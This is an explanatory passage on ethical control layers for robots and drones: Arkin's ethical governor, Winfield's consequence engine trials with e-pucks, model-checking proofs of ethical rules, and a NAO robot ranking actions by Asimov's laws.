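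Like a penalty term, the adaptor responds only after harm has happened, but it takes away the drone's weapons without changing the controller. The drone therefore gets no better at predicting damage. However, the score can only rise during a mission, so without an override, each bad outcome can only make the drone less destructive.

Another module, the responsibility advisor, makes an operator read and accept every obligation before the mission. It also explains refusals. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that two people would have to sign off before the drone could attack against the governor's advice, and that a message would go to military lawyers for later review.

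### Can a robot tell who is a civilian?

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and prominent critic of autonomous weapons, argues that robots cannot reliably distinguish civilians from combatants. He does not think better cameras would be enough, because a person's status can depend on what they are doing and why, and recognising that takes human judgement.

Arkin and colleagues concede that accurate identification is beyond current technology in most situations. They expect machines to eventually surpass humans at this, with faster processing, a wider range of sensors and data from many vantage points. They add that the drone would hold fire until the identification was certain enough, and could try to gather more information in the meantime.

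A certainty threshold is a reasonable way to handle poor sensor data. It helps less with judgement, since a farmer who carries a rifle to protect his goats may look like a fighter from every angle. The threshold also helps only if the drone's confidence is accurate, and a system can be highly confident that the farmer is a fighter when he is not.

### Can a table decide what is proportionate?

Under the law, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage, but there is no formula for comparing the two. Critics say no table can settle that comparison. Sharkey accepts that software could help find the least harmful way to carry out an attack, but he considers the decision to attack at all much harder.

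The governor's table shows the difficulty, since levels 3 and 4 allow the same damage, which means the distinction between them has no effect, and level 5 allows even high damage, with no upper bound. These details would be easy to fix, and Arkin's group offered the values only as examples. Commanders also have to make this trade-off somehow, and a written table at least lets lawyers examine and debate it before an attack.

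The table's inputs are harder to defend. Someone has to decide whether a convoy's military necessity rates a 2 or a 3, and that decision requires much of the moral judgement the table seems to replace. Arkin's group describes the targets' military necessity as relatively low when introducing the two scenarios, but as moderate when discussing the convoy. In a real mission, a difference like that could move a target to a row that permits more civilian deaths.

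### Is the governor ethical, and who is responsible?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias has questioned whether an ethical governor is a sound concept. One reason for doubt is that its rules are laws and military orders, which can permit or require things that are wrong. The army that flies the drone also writes the rules of engagement, scores the targets and controls the overrides, so the governor restrains the drone only as far as the army wants. Arkin and colleagues claim only that the robot would enforce a particular morality derived from international conventions. They also argue that the laws of war contain a good deal of compassion, for instance towards civilians and the wounded. That defence works better for the Geneva Conventions than for military orders, such as an order to engage every enemy convoy.

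Matthias had earlier described a "responsibility gap". He argued that an operator cannot predict what a learning machine will do, so it is unjust to blame the operator for its actions. Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, similarly argued that it would be unfair to hold a commander responsible for a war crime by a fully autonomous robot.

Arkin's group replies that its ethical modules use no neural networks or other learning that people cannot inspect. The rules may change between missions, but not during one, and the operator must see and accept the changes. Matthias himself wrote that people can check and correct a machine's rules as long as it stores them as symbols. The group believes that the responsibility advisor solves Sparrow's problem by making each person's responsibility explicit in advance.

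The reply closes the gap for the governor's rules but not for the rest of the drone. If a neural network identifies the target and mistakes a wedding for a gathering of soldiers, the governor may apply every rule correctly and still permit the attack. The operator will have ticked a box for each obligation, which establishes who accepted the risk, but could not have foreseen that particular mistake.

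### Tests and policy since 2009

Arkin did not know whether the Pentagon would ever use his governor. "You just finish the project, hand it in, and get little or no feedback," he told Communications of the ACM. He later adapted the idea for robots that work with patients and caregivers.

The 2009 simulations left open how to measure whether an autonomous weapon behaves ethically. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has since taken up that question in a programme called Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV). DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts, including ones for Lockheed Martin and the University of New South Wales. Kitware (2024), a software company that received another, valued its contract at $3.9 million.

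ASIMOV's teams are developing software that generates many variations of a military scenario, with increasing ethical difficulty, and benchmarks that score how ready a system is to handle them. The programme does not build weapons or governors. Its software could have generated versions of the funeral scenario in which the cemetery was in a different place, the map did not show it, or children were present. It is uncertain whether anyone can produce a meaningful score. "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible," said T. J. Klausutis, who manages the programme. According to the programme page, DARPA's *ASIMOV*, following the commander's intent is a key part of what the benchmarks should cover. A high score might therefore partly reflect obedience, which is good in a drone only when the commander's intentions are good.

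US policy does not depend on such a score. The rules in force in mid-2026 required reviews to ensure that commanders and operators could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report. A drone without a governor could meet that standard. Campaigners want a stricter standard, meaningful human control, and the UN Secretary-General has called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

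The Pentagon has been moving towards more autonomy in weapons. Its targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, now envisions systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them, and says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but provides none. In early June, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Anthropic, whose AI tools the Pentagon uses on classified networks, fell out with the Pentagon after insisting that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

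Any new rule will also need a definition of what it covers, and Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The institutions are going ahead without an agreed definition. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reported that the command would be created in about a year. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that its planners had an internal memo with near-term deadlines by early December.

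One current proposal resembles a small part of the governor. NDTV reports that several targeting experts have suggested automating more of the target-checking process, for example by comparing targets with public sites such as Google Maps and flagging anomalies for a person to review. The doctrine was revised weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an Iranian elementary school beside a naval base. An automated comparison could catch a school or cemetery missing from a military map if the public map shows it and someone has time to look.

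## Small robots that simulate the consequences of their actions

Arkin's governor treats holding fire as the safe choice, but doing nothing isn't always safe. If a person is about to walk into a hole, a robot that stands by lets them fall, so a cautious robot has to compare the consequences of acting and not acting. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) made that comparison with a consequence engine, which they tested on e-pucks, small wheeled robots designed for teaching engineering.

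### How the engine chooses an action

The engine runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller, which can drive the robot without it. At the start of each cycle, the engine copies the current positions and headings of the robot and the people near it into a simulator. For each candidate action, such as driving to a particular spot, it simulates the robot doing it while everyone else keeps moving, and an evaluator scores how dangerous the result is for the robot and, separately, for each person. A rule that Winfield and colleagues call the safety/ethical logic turns the scores into weights, which the controller uses to select an action.

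In an example of the rule, a robot and a person are both heading for a hole, and the robot has four options. The danger scale runs from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), and a low-speed collision scores 4.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, person falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
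| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, person falls into the hole |

The rule has two branches:

- If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, choose an action that is safe for the robot.
- Otherwise, choose the action that is least dangerous for the person.

The person's scores are 10, 10, 4 and 10. Because they differ, the second branch applies, and the robot goes ahead and to the right even though it will probably bump into the person. If the person were standing well away from the hole, their four scores would all be 0, so the first branch would apply and the robot could go left or stand still.

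A robot that minimised the total danger would make the same choice, because going right totals 8 and every alternative totals at least 10. The two methods differ if the collision would wreck the robot. Going right would then score 10 for the robot and 14 in total, so a robot that minimised the total would let the person fall. A robot following the rule would still go right, because its own score doesn't count once its actions make any difference to the person. That priority is easy to defend when the person might die, but the rule would also make the robot drive into the hole to lower a person's danger from 1 to 0.

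Winfield and colleagues compare their rule to Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot from injuring a human or, through inaction, letting a human come to harm. They don't claim that an ethicist would accept the robot as ethical. Someone has to choose the danger scores. If a collision with a frail person were scored 10, all four of the person's scores would be equal, and the robot would act to protect itself.

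### The time budget

The engine has to finish its simulations before the positions it started from are out of date. It began a new cycle every half second, and its simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate about 300 seconds in each cycle. Winfield and colleagues chose to simulate each candidate action for 10 seconds, which left time for about 30 actions. In 10 seconds the robot could travel up to a metre, nearly half the length of its 2.2-metre arena.

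Thirty actions were too few to cover the whole arena, so the designers laid a grid of 6 by 5 points over a one-metre square around the hole and the robot's goal. Each action was to drive to one of these points, some of which were inside the hole.

Looking 20 seconds ahead would have halved the number of candidates to 15. A faster computer would ease that limit. But Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018) point out in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* that a simulation that runs far enough ahead will predict danger from almost every action, leaving the robot unable to act. For a similar reason, the delivery robot with the largest collision penalty never left its depot.

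Forecasts also become less accurate the further ahead they extend. The engine limits this error by replacing its forecasts every half second with new ones based on updated positions, so its predictions improve as the robot gets closer to the person.

### Three trials with e-pucks

The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. A second e-puck acted as the proxy human. It drove straight ahead and turned away from obstacles that its infrared sensors detected, but it had no information about the hole.

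In the first trial the robot was alone, and the straight line to its goal ran through the hole. The engine steered it around the hole in every run.

The second trial added the proxy human, which headed straight for the hole. When the engine predicted that the proxy would fall in, the robot left its route and drove into the proxy's path. The proxy's obstacle avoidance turned it away from the hole, and the robot then continued to its goal. The rescue worked in every run, though Winfield and colleagues do not give the number of runs. It depended on the proxy swerving, which a person looking at a phone might not do.

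In the third trial, two proxies headed for the hole from the same distance. Winfield (2014) gives the results of all 33 runs in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, a blog post with the same title as the paper. The robot rescued one proxy in 16 runs, both in 3 (9 per cent) and neither in 14, so it rescued at least one in about 58 per cent of runs. In total, it saved 22 of the 66 proxies, or one in three. The sample is small, and a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the 58 per cent figure runs from about 41 to 73 per cent.

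### Why the robot wavered between two people

The robot had enough time to rescue one proxy even in the runs where it rescued neither. In the videos, Winfield saw the robot start towards one proxy, turn almost immediately towards the other and lose the time it needed to reach either. In a later review, *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (2018), Winfield partly blamed the engine's constant re-evaluation, which made the robot "pathologically indecisive". A humanoid version by Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) wavered in the same way, so the e-puck hardware was not the cause.

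The engine's forecasting method probably contributed. It simulated each action as if the robot would stick to it for the full 10 seconds, but the robot could choose again after half a second. A forecast that the robot would save the first proxy was true only if the robot kept going, and the evaluation rule gave no extra points for doing so. When both proxies were equally close and in equal danger, a small change in their positions could reverse the ranking.

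Noise in the robots' starting positions and times helped by breaking the tie, so in some runs the engine detected danger to one proxy first. The engine updated only twice a second, so the robot could already be moving toward that proxy before the engine detected the danger to the other. After the first rescue, the robot faced the same situation as in the second trial, and in three runs it still had time to rescue the other proxy.

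A rule that made the robot pick one proxy at random and stick with it would probably have saved at least one in most runs. Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out such a rule because they wanted to test a balanced dilemma and thought that ethicists should choose the rule. A reader of Winfield's blog replied that Asimov had already dealt with the problem in his novel *The Robots of Dawn*, where a robot facing two equal harms picks one at random and then doesn't hesitate.

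Leaving the choice to ethicists doesn't settle what the robot should do in the meantime, and in 14 runs it let both proxies reach the hole. Few ethicists would prefer that outcome to rescuing one proxy at random. The rule was misspecified because it gave the robot a reason to rescue each proxy but no reason to finish one rescue before starting another.

### How much of the success belonged to the engine?

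The robot had a lot of outside help. A commercial motion-capture system tracked reflective markers on top of each e-puck, so the robot never had to recognise a person or estimate where they were going. The simulator needed more computing power than the e-puck had, so it ran on a laptop connected to the robot over WiFi. The programmers built the world model in advance, including the location of the hole, and the robot could not respond to changes in its environment. The engine also assumed that each proxy would continue in a straight line at its current speed, which was nearly true because the same team had programmed the proxies to drive straight.

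Winfield and colleagues also gave the robot a hand-designed function that raised the score of actions bringing it closer to an endangered proxy. The function had no effect when no proxy was in danger. They say it was not strictly necessary but significantly improved the robot's reaction times.

The two-branch rule was partly an idealisation. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rebuilt the engine so that they could prove properties of it. Their paper, *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, reports that the e-puck selected actions by a weighted sum of distance to the goal, danger to the robot, danger to the proxies and distance to the proxies. The designers chose the weights so that the sum gave the same priorities as the rule. Anyone checking those priorities would have had to work them out from the weights, which is harder than reading two branches.

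The engine predicted danger to the proxy in time and kept the robot's own route clear of the hole. But the rescue may not have needed 30 simulations. A much simpler robot could extend the proxy's current path in a straight line and drive towards the proxy if the line crosses the hole. With the same tracking data and map, this robot might have done just as well in the second trial. Winfield and colleagues did not test a robot like this, or their own robot without the pull towards people in danger. They presented the work as a proof of principle, and it shows that a simple robot with a laptop can simulate dozens of possible futures and act on them in real time.

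Amanda Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, is sceptical about calling the result ethical. She objects that the programmers set the robot's preferences and that its behaviour is specific to one situation. She adds that robots described as ethical are often dealing with safety. Her objection to preset preferences applies to any ethical layer, and she also raises it against Arkin's governor. The robot's narrow behaviour is a more serious problem here, because all three trials used the same hole.

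### Moving through a crowded corridor

Blum and colleagues tested the engine in a less scripted setting, with six e-pucks sharing a corridor 2.2 metres long and 1 metre wide. One had the engine and had to travel the length of the corridor at no more than 10 centimetres per second. The other five started at random places, facing random directions, and each moved at its own randomly chosen speed. They drove straight ahead and turned only to avoid nearby obstacles, like people absorbed in their phones.

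The evaluation rule classed an action as dangerous if the simulation showed another robot coming within 22 centimetres at any time. Each action had a base value that was higher the closer it took the robot to the far end. A dangerous action typically lost 100 times the largest base value available, a penalty so large that it worked as a ban whenever a safe action existed. If every action was dangerous, they all lost the same amount, so by that formula the robot would take the one that made the most progress. A designer might prefer the robot to choose the action that keeps it furthest from people in that situation.

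For comparison, the robot also made the journey without the engine. It drove straight for the far end and avoided collisions using only its infrared sensors, which have a range of a few centimetres. Blum and colleagues ran each version 54 times with real robots and 88 times in simulation, with matching starting positions.

| Measure (average) | Real robots, no engine | Real robots, engine | Simulation, no engine | Simulation, engine |
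|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time with another robot within 22 cm | 25.2% | 2.0% | 22.3% | 0.3% |
| Journey time | 19.6 s | 31.6 s | 25.3 s | 35.8 s |
| Distance travelled | 1.93 m | 2.65 m | 1.93 m | 2.45 m |

With real robots, the engine cut the time spent too close to others from a quarter of the journey to a fiftieth. The robot travelled 37 per cent further and took 61 per cent longer, with time rising more than distance because the robot could also stop and wait. That delay might be fine for a hospital robot delivering bed linen, but it is more of a problem in an emergency, which Blum and colleagues give as an example of when a robot needs to move fast through a crowd.

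Winfield's 2018 review describes these results too favourably. It reports that the chance of another robot coming within the safety distance "falls to zero" with a relatively small increase in distance travelled. The measured share was 2 per cent with real robots and slightly above zero even in simulation, and the review doesn't mention the extra time.

The comparison also favoured the engine. The robot without it had no instruction to stay 22 centimetres away from other robots, and its sensors could not detect them at that distance. The robot with the engine received accurate positions for every robot around it from the motion-capture system, so some of the improvement must have come from better information. A fairer comparison would have used a robot that received the same positions and simply turned away from any robot that came too close. Blum and colleagues did not test one, so how much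 of the improvement came from prediction is unknown. They also measured how close the robots came to each other, which is not the same as harm, because the infrared sensors were already there to prevent collisions.

Still, the random starting positions partly address Sharkey's objection about narrowness, because the engine dealt with 54 arrangements of moving obstacles that nobody had trained the robot on.

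### Hazards the robot has never met

Blum and colleagues explain the appeal of prediction with a scheme from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. "Darwinian" creatures adapt only through natural selection. "Skinnerian" creatures try actions and, if they survive, repeat the ones that work. "Popperian" creatures test actions in an internal model and discard the bad ones before trying them. The evolved parking car is Darwinian in this sense, and a robot trained with a reward function is Skinnerian. Blum and colleagues class a robot with a consequence engine as Popperian.

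The engine has the practical advantage that it can respond to a new arrangement of hazards without retraining. If workers dig the hole half a metre further to the left, someone enters the new coordinates and the next cycle of simulations uses them. A controller trained with a penalty has no such entry to edit, though it may still cope with the new hole if its training was varied enough. None of these experiments compared the two designs.

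Ordinary safety engineering relies on designers to list hazards in advance, but the engine can find some of them while the robot is running. In the corridor, for example, one robot could bounce off a wall and another could turn to avoid the first, putting both in the engine robot's way. No designer had written a rule for that sequence, but the engine could predict it because its simulation included the walls and how the robots avoid each other.

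Forecasts could also help a robot explain its behavior. Winfield's 2018 review proposes, as a thought experiment, a care robot that reruns its simulations to answer questions such as "why did you just do that?" or "what would you do if I fell down?" A controller trained with a penalty usually has no record of predicted outcomes, so it couldn't answer this way. The robot's answers would be only as reliable as its simulations.

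The engine can avoid only the hazards that its world model represents. If a second hole opens in the floor and nobody adds it to the model, the person in the simulation walks safely across solid ground. The evaluator scores every action as safe, the first branch of the rule applies, and the robot continues to its goal. A robot with no model, but with a sensor that detects sudden drops, might at least stop itself at the edge.

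The corridor results suggest how much accuracy matters. In the simulated runs, the same simulator produced both the forecasts and the events, and the robot spent 0.3 per cent of its time too close to others. With real robots, where the forecasts could be wrong, the share was about six times as high. The comparison is not exact, because Blum and colleagues discarded the 10 to 20 per cent of simulated runs in which a robot got stuck. In a separate test of the forecasts, they traced most of the error to the motion-capture system. Its calibration plate was placed by hand, and its map of the arena was rotated by about 3 degrees.

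A model can also be wrong about how people behave. Winfield describes a follow-up in which two robots, both with the engine, approached each other like pedestrians on a pavement. They passed without trouble in four runs out of five. In the other run, each predicted that the other would go straight on, so they turned into the same path and had to dodge back and forth before passing. A straight-line forecast also leaves out the way people watch robots and react to them. Blum and colleagues note that simple models describe pedestrians reasonably well in some situations, including panicking crowds, but want future robots to use more realistic models, possibly learned by the robot.

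Even with better physics, a simulation would miss some kinds of harm. Dennis and Fisher point out that simulation is not an effective way to establish risks to a person's autonomy, and that it would be difficult to simulate how private information spreads within a family. An engine might predict exactly where an elderly man will walk and how likely he is to trip on a step, and send the robot to block his way. Unless the designers have given it some way to represent what he wants, it cannot take into account that he knew about the step and wanted to go out anyway.

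## Formal proof that an ethical layer obeys its rules

The e-puck with the consequence engine rescued a lone proxy human in every run, but those successes can't rule out a later failure. Engineers in safety-critical fields prefer to supplement tests with formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated requirement. They can prove little about a whole robot moving among people, because nobody can describe everything the people might do. The main engineering argument for a separate ethical layer is that it is a small program with few inputs, which engineers can check without the rest of the robot.

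### How model checking works

Model checking can automate such proofs. A state is the value of every variable in a program at one moment. The model checker starts from the initial state, follows every possible next step and records each new state it reaches. Along the way it tests a property that an engineer has written, such as "the robot never selects a harmful action when a harmless one is available". If the property fails, the checker prints the steps that led to the failure, known as a counterexample. If it runs out of new states without finding a failure, the property holds for every possible run of the program.

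Suppose a layer chooses between two actions, and a simulator labels each one "safe" or "harmful". The checker tries all four combinations of labels. With ten actions there are 1,024 combinations, and with more labels the number grows much faster. This growth is the method's main practical problem. The checker also needs a finite number of states, but a robot can stand at infinitely many points on a floor. Engineers therefore simplify the system first, and the proof applies to the simplified version.

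### The consequence engine on a grid

In 2015, Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the e-puck's engine so that a model checker could explore it. They replaced its weighted sum with a filter that keeps the actions with the least total harm to humans and then, among those, the ones with the least harm to the robot. The robot takes whichever remaining action brings it closest to its goal. The robot's safety therefore decides between actions that are equally safe for humans, whereas Winfield's original rule ignored the robot's safety once a person was at risk.

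The test world was a 5 by 5 grid with a hole in the centre. The robot and two simulated humans started along one side. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each human had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole.

The checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that the humans never fell into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a human. Dennis and colleagues then checked a weaker property: if the robot believes that a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, that human never falls into the hole. This held for both humans.

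They also exported the model to PRISM, a checker that calculates probabilities. The first human never fell into the hole, but the second fell in with a probability of 0.71875. This is consistent with the proof, because whenever the second human needed rescuing and fell in, the robot had no safe path and the proven property did not apply.

The robot caused the problem with its own first move, which was always to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, because it could not yet detect that anyone was in danger. The engine evaluates one action at a time, so it cannot account for a harmless move now leaving the robot with no harmless move later. Model checking exposed this weakness, even though the robot satisfied a property that sounds reassuring.

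The probabilities from PRISM also differ widely from the e-pucks' results. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the crude grid, in which the robot could cross the whole arena in one step.

They got a more general result by removing the grid. They gave the engine four unnamed actions and let each have any combination of four outcomes: human in the hole, robot in the hole, human in a collision, robot in a collision. That makes 16 possible sets of outcomes for each action and 65,536 cases in all. The checker proved that the engine selects an action predicted to put a human in the hole only if every other action would do the same. It also proved that the engine sends the robot into the hole only if every alternative would either do the same or put a human in the hole or in a collision.

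The second result confirms that the rebuilt engine has the same weakness as Winfield's rule. The robot would destroy itself to prevent a person from being lightly bumped. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their language cannot express an exception for such cases.

### "Never executes a plan it knows is unethical"

*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, an earlier paper by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, proves a broader guarantee for uncrewed aircraft. It gives an aircraft's decision-making software an ethical policy that ranks principles by how bad it is to break them. The paper proves that the software never executes a plan it has identified as unethical unless it has no ethical plan. If every plan breaks some principle, the software picks the least unethical plan.

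*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) developed the approach further. In one scenario, an aircraft has to make an emergency landing. Its policy ranks harm to people as worst, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. The available landing sites may include an empty field, an empty public road, a field with overhead power lines and a field containing people. The checker went through every combination of available plans and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road only when no empty field is available.

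In this guarantee, "executes" refers to the plan that the software selects, and a gust of wind or a jammed rudder can still take the aircraft off course. Fisher said in a talk that verifying the software establishes what the system tries to do and why, but not what it does.

In the theorem, "knows" refers only to what the software believes, and those beliefs can be false. Suppose an aircraft with a failing engine can land in a field or on a road. A farm worker is lying in the field's long grass, and the camera does not detect him. The software believes that the field is empty and that landing on the road might damage a crash barrier, so it lands in the field and kills the worker. The theorem still holds, because the software did not know that the plan was unethical.

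The exception "unless it has no ethical plan" depends on which options the planner, a separate program, proposes. If the planner fails to propose a second empty field a little further on, the software may land on the road without violating the theorem.

### A house that would not evacuate

"Unethical" means whatever the policy ranks as unethical, and even experts can write a policy that forbids the right action. Dennis and Fisher (2024) give an example from their own work in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*. They programmed a smart home with the principle of double effect, which, among other conditions, forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one.

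The test case was a fire at night. The home could turn on the lights and start an evacuation. In the dark, people needed the lights on to see their way out. The designers gave people's safety a value of 10 and gave the lights a value of −1, because they use electricity. The total was 9, so the home should have started the evacuation. But the principle ruled it out, because having the lights on was a slightly bad consequence and also the means of getting people out.

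Each line of the model looks sensible, and Dennis and Fisher think many people asked to approve it would have missed the problem. The original system's developers could not agree on a remedy. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards listing electricity use as a later effect of the lights, so that the bad consequence is no longer the means of escape. It is uncomfortable that people's lives should depend on this modelling choice.

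A proof that the home applied double effect correctly would not have caught this error. Dennis and Fisher therefore recommend a second kind of check, in which people choose scenarios with a clear right answer and verify that the system gives it. One property to check is "Always evacuate in a fire, by day or night." These checks can find mistakes in the rules themselves, but only in scenarios that somebody thought to include.

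### A layer that proposes its own actions

Another weakness of the grid model was that it was written separately from the program that ran the robot. In 2019, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues narrowed the gap between model and program in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. They wrote the layer's decision rules in a restricted form of Python and built a tool that translated them automatically for the model checker.

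In the test, one NAO, a small humanoid robot, ran the layer while a second NAO acted as a proxy for a human. The robot's ordinary controller proposes walking to either of two objects, one of which the designers have marked as dangerous. The layer simulates both options. If both would let the proxy get too close to danger, the layer generates three more options, each a point where the robot could intercept the proxy. Unlike Arkin's governor, this layer can start an action that the controller did not propose.

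The layer ranks the options by a version of Asimov's laws, with human safety first, then obedience, then the robot's own safety. It records its beliefs, its comparisons and the rule it used, so people can reconstruct a decision later. In the trials, the robot avoided danger when left to itself, walked towards it when ordered to, and ignored an order when the proxy needed rescuing. Bremner and colleagues report one demonstration of each behaviour, which they describe as representative, and give no success rates.

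The logs also helped explain why the robot in the basic version met the proxy from the side during rescues. Its predictions of walking times were inaccurate. Bremner and colleagues then added a low-priority rule that favoured arriving early and waiting. With that rule, and a smaller danger zone to suit the arena, the robot reached the proxy's path in time, though much closer to the dangerous object.

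### What the checker could prove, and how long it took

Bremner and colleagues checked one property for each of Asimov's laws. The property for the first law, for example, is that the layer selects a task that puts the human in significant danger only if the alternative is worse for the human. They ran the checks on an ordinary desktop computer.

| Tasks compared | Restrictions on the inputs | States | Time per property |
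|---|---|---|---|
| Two | None | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| Three | None | Not known | Stopped after a week |
| Three | Comparisons must be consistent | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

Adding a third task multiplied the number of states by more than 1,400, even with restrictions. When Bremner and colleagues tested whether the layer always selects a task, the checker quickly found a case where it selects none, because the first task was better than the second, the second better than the third, and the third better than the first. The restrictions excluded such cycles, which real distances cannot form, and this let the checker prove the property in about three days. Bremner and colleagues accept that such assumptions may be wrong in other systems, and they suggest a monitor that reacts if the running robot ever violates them.

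The exhaustive check used three tasks, on the grounds that the layer generates three interception points. In the rescue trials, however, the robot compared five options: the three points and the two objects. A fault that appears only with five options is unlikely, since the layer compares them in pairs, but the check did not cover five.

The proof also leaves out the simulator and the distance thresholds. In most trials the layer treated anything within 1.5 metres of the dangerous object as too close, but the checker never used that number. It considered only the possible results of each comparison: the first task is better, the second is better, or neither is. The proof would still hold with a threshold of one centimetre, even though the robot would then let the proxy walk almost all the way to the object.

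### Rules that are easy to check

A model checker works best with simple rules, but ethical decisions are often complicated. In their 2018 survey, Dennis and Fisher write that an ethical layer may have to weigh several values, draw on different kinds of evidence, work in real time, suggest actions of its own and explain its choices, and that engineers must be able to verify it. These demands can conflict. Weighing many scores might capture more of what people care about, but they warn that it makes a system harder to understand and verify. A strict ranking like Asimov's laws is easier to check, partly because it rules out trading a small risk to a person for a large benefit elsewhere.

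They also imagine a robot that looks after an owner who smokes at home. They would want the robot to make sure the owner understands the dangers and then leave him alone. A model checker could verify that the ethical layer obeys the rule "do not intervene if the owner understands", but not that the robot had interpreted his answer correctly.

### Proofs about trained controllers

Training a controller with a penalty doesn't give engineers a rule to verify. A car trained to park loses points if it crashes in one trial out of twenty, but it breaks no rule. To prove something about the car, engineers have to add a requirement by hand, such as "when the front sensor reads less than 5 centimetres, the motor never drives forwards".

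For a network as small as the parking car's, that check is feasible in principle. A verification tool can take a range of readings, calculate the limits on what each unit in the network can produce, and use them to calculate the limits on the outputs. If those output limits satisfy the requirement, it holds for every reading in the range, including readings that never occurred in training. There is an international competition for such tools, and *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) cites a report on its first three years.

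But the requirement covers only the car's immediate reaction to its sensors. To prove that the car never hits a child, engineers would also have to model how the car and the child move over many steps. If the car steers by camera, they would have to define which possible images contain a child, which nobody knows how to do. In 2024, Dennis and Fisher thought that formally verifying ethics learned purely from data might be beyond current capabilities, which would leave engineers with testing and other informal methods.

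An ethical layer still relies on other parts of the robot to recognise people, so it does not remove the camera problem. In 2018, Dennis and Fisher proposed having one module apply the rules and others supply the evidence, so that engineers can verify the rules separately.

A separate ethical layer has a clearer advantage when the controller changes. Retraining a neural network alters its weights, so engineers have to repeat any proof about the old network. A check of the ethical layer that covers every possible combination of inputs remains valid with the new controller, as long as the layer stays the same.

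Formal proof can also be combined with learning. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a system could learn its users' values, store them as explicit rules and check those rules against standard scenarios while the system is in use. For example, a home robot might learn that its owner hates being woken at night and adopt a rule against waking him. Checking that rule against a fire scenario could reveal the problem before a real fire.

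## Humanoid robots following Asimov's laws, and the one-line change that reverses them

A model checker can confirm that a layer puts human safety before obedience only after someone has put both into a form that a program can compare. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) represented them as numbers in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*. They gave a NAO, the robot model that Bremner and colleagues later used, an ethical layer based on the same three laws from Asimov. In a companion study, they changed one line of a similar layer, and the robot stopped helping the person beside it and began competing with her or making her lose.

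### The robot's model of a person

The arena measured 3 by 2.5 metres and contained two small tables, A and B. In each experiment the designers declared one table dangerous. A second NAO acted as the proxy human and could give the first one a spoken order, such as "Go to location B". About once a second, the robot went through these steps:

1. It guessed where the person was going by comparing the direction of their gaze with the direction of each table.
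2. It listed up to five places it could go itself: the two tables and three points spaced evenly along the person's expected path. It dropped any place it could not reach before the person.
3. A simulation module predicted where the robot and the person would end up in each case.
4. An evaluation module turned each outcome into a single score, and the layer could then replace the robot's current goal with the best option.

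Five options are few compared with the 30 that the e-puck's consequence engine simulated. Vanderelst and Winfield defend the small number by citing research that suggests people consider only two or three strategies at a time.

The simulated person walks straight to their goal and stops if they come within half a metre of the robot. The closer they end up to the dangerous table, the less safe they are, and they prefer the robot to follow their orders. Vanderelst and Winfield would like future models to also include people's emotions. They expect the model of the person to be the hardest part of such a layer to build, but they think a narrow model could be enough for a robot with a narrow job, such as a shopping assistant that has to predict when to approach a customer.

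### From distance to safety

The simulation module computes safety from the predicted final distance d, in metres, between a person or robot and the dangerous table:

S(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(d − t))), with β = 10 and t = 0.25.

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 to near 1. The constant t is the distance at which the score reaches one half, and β sets how steeply the curve rises. Vanderelst and Winfield chose both values arbitrarily and report that other values give similar results.

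| Distance from the danger | Safety score |
|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.08 |
| 0.25 m | 0.50 |
| 0.36 m | 0.75 |
| 0.5 m | 0.92 |
| 1 m | 0.999 |

The layer treats the person as safe if their score is above 0.75. Setting S(d) to 0.75 gives e^(−10(d − 0.25)) = 1/3, so d = 0.25 + (ln 3)/10, or about 0.36 metres. The layer treats anyone the robot predicts will end up closer than that as in danger.

The proxy was in less danger than the formula implies. Collision detection stopped both robots half a metre from each other and from their goal, but the simulation assumed that an unobstructed person would walk all the way to the table. Without a rescue, the proxy would therefore have stopped at a distance that scores 0.92, which the layer classifies as safe.

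### Obeying an order or stopping a person

The evaluation rule combines the person's safety, S_p, the robot's safety, S_r, and a command term, C. The command term is 1 if an action carries out an order, −1 if it ignores one and 0 if nobody has given one. The desirability D of an action is

- S_r + 0.75 × C, if S_p is above 0.75
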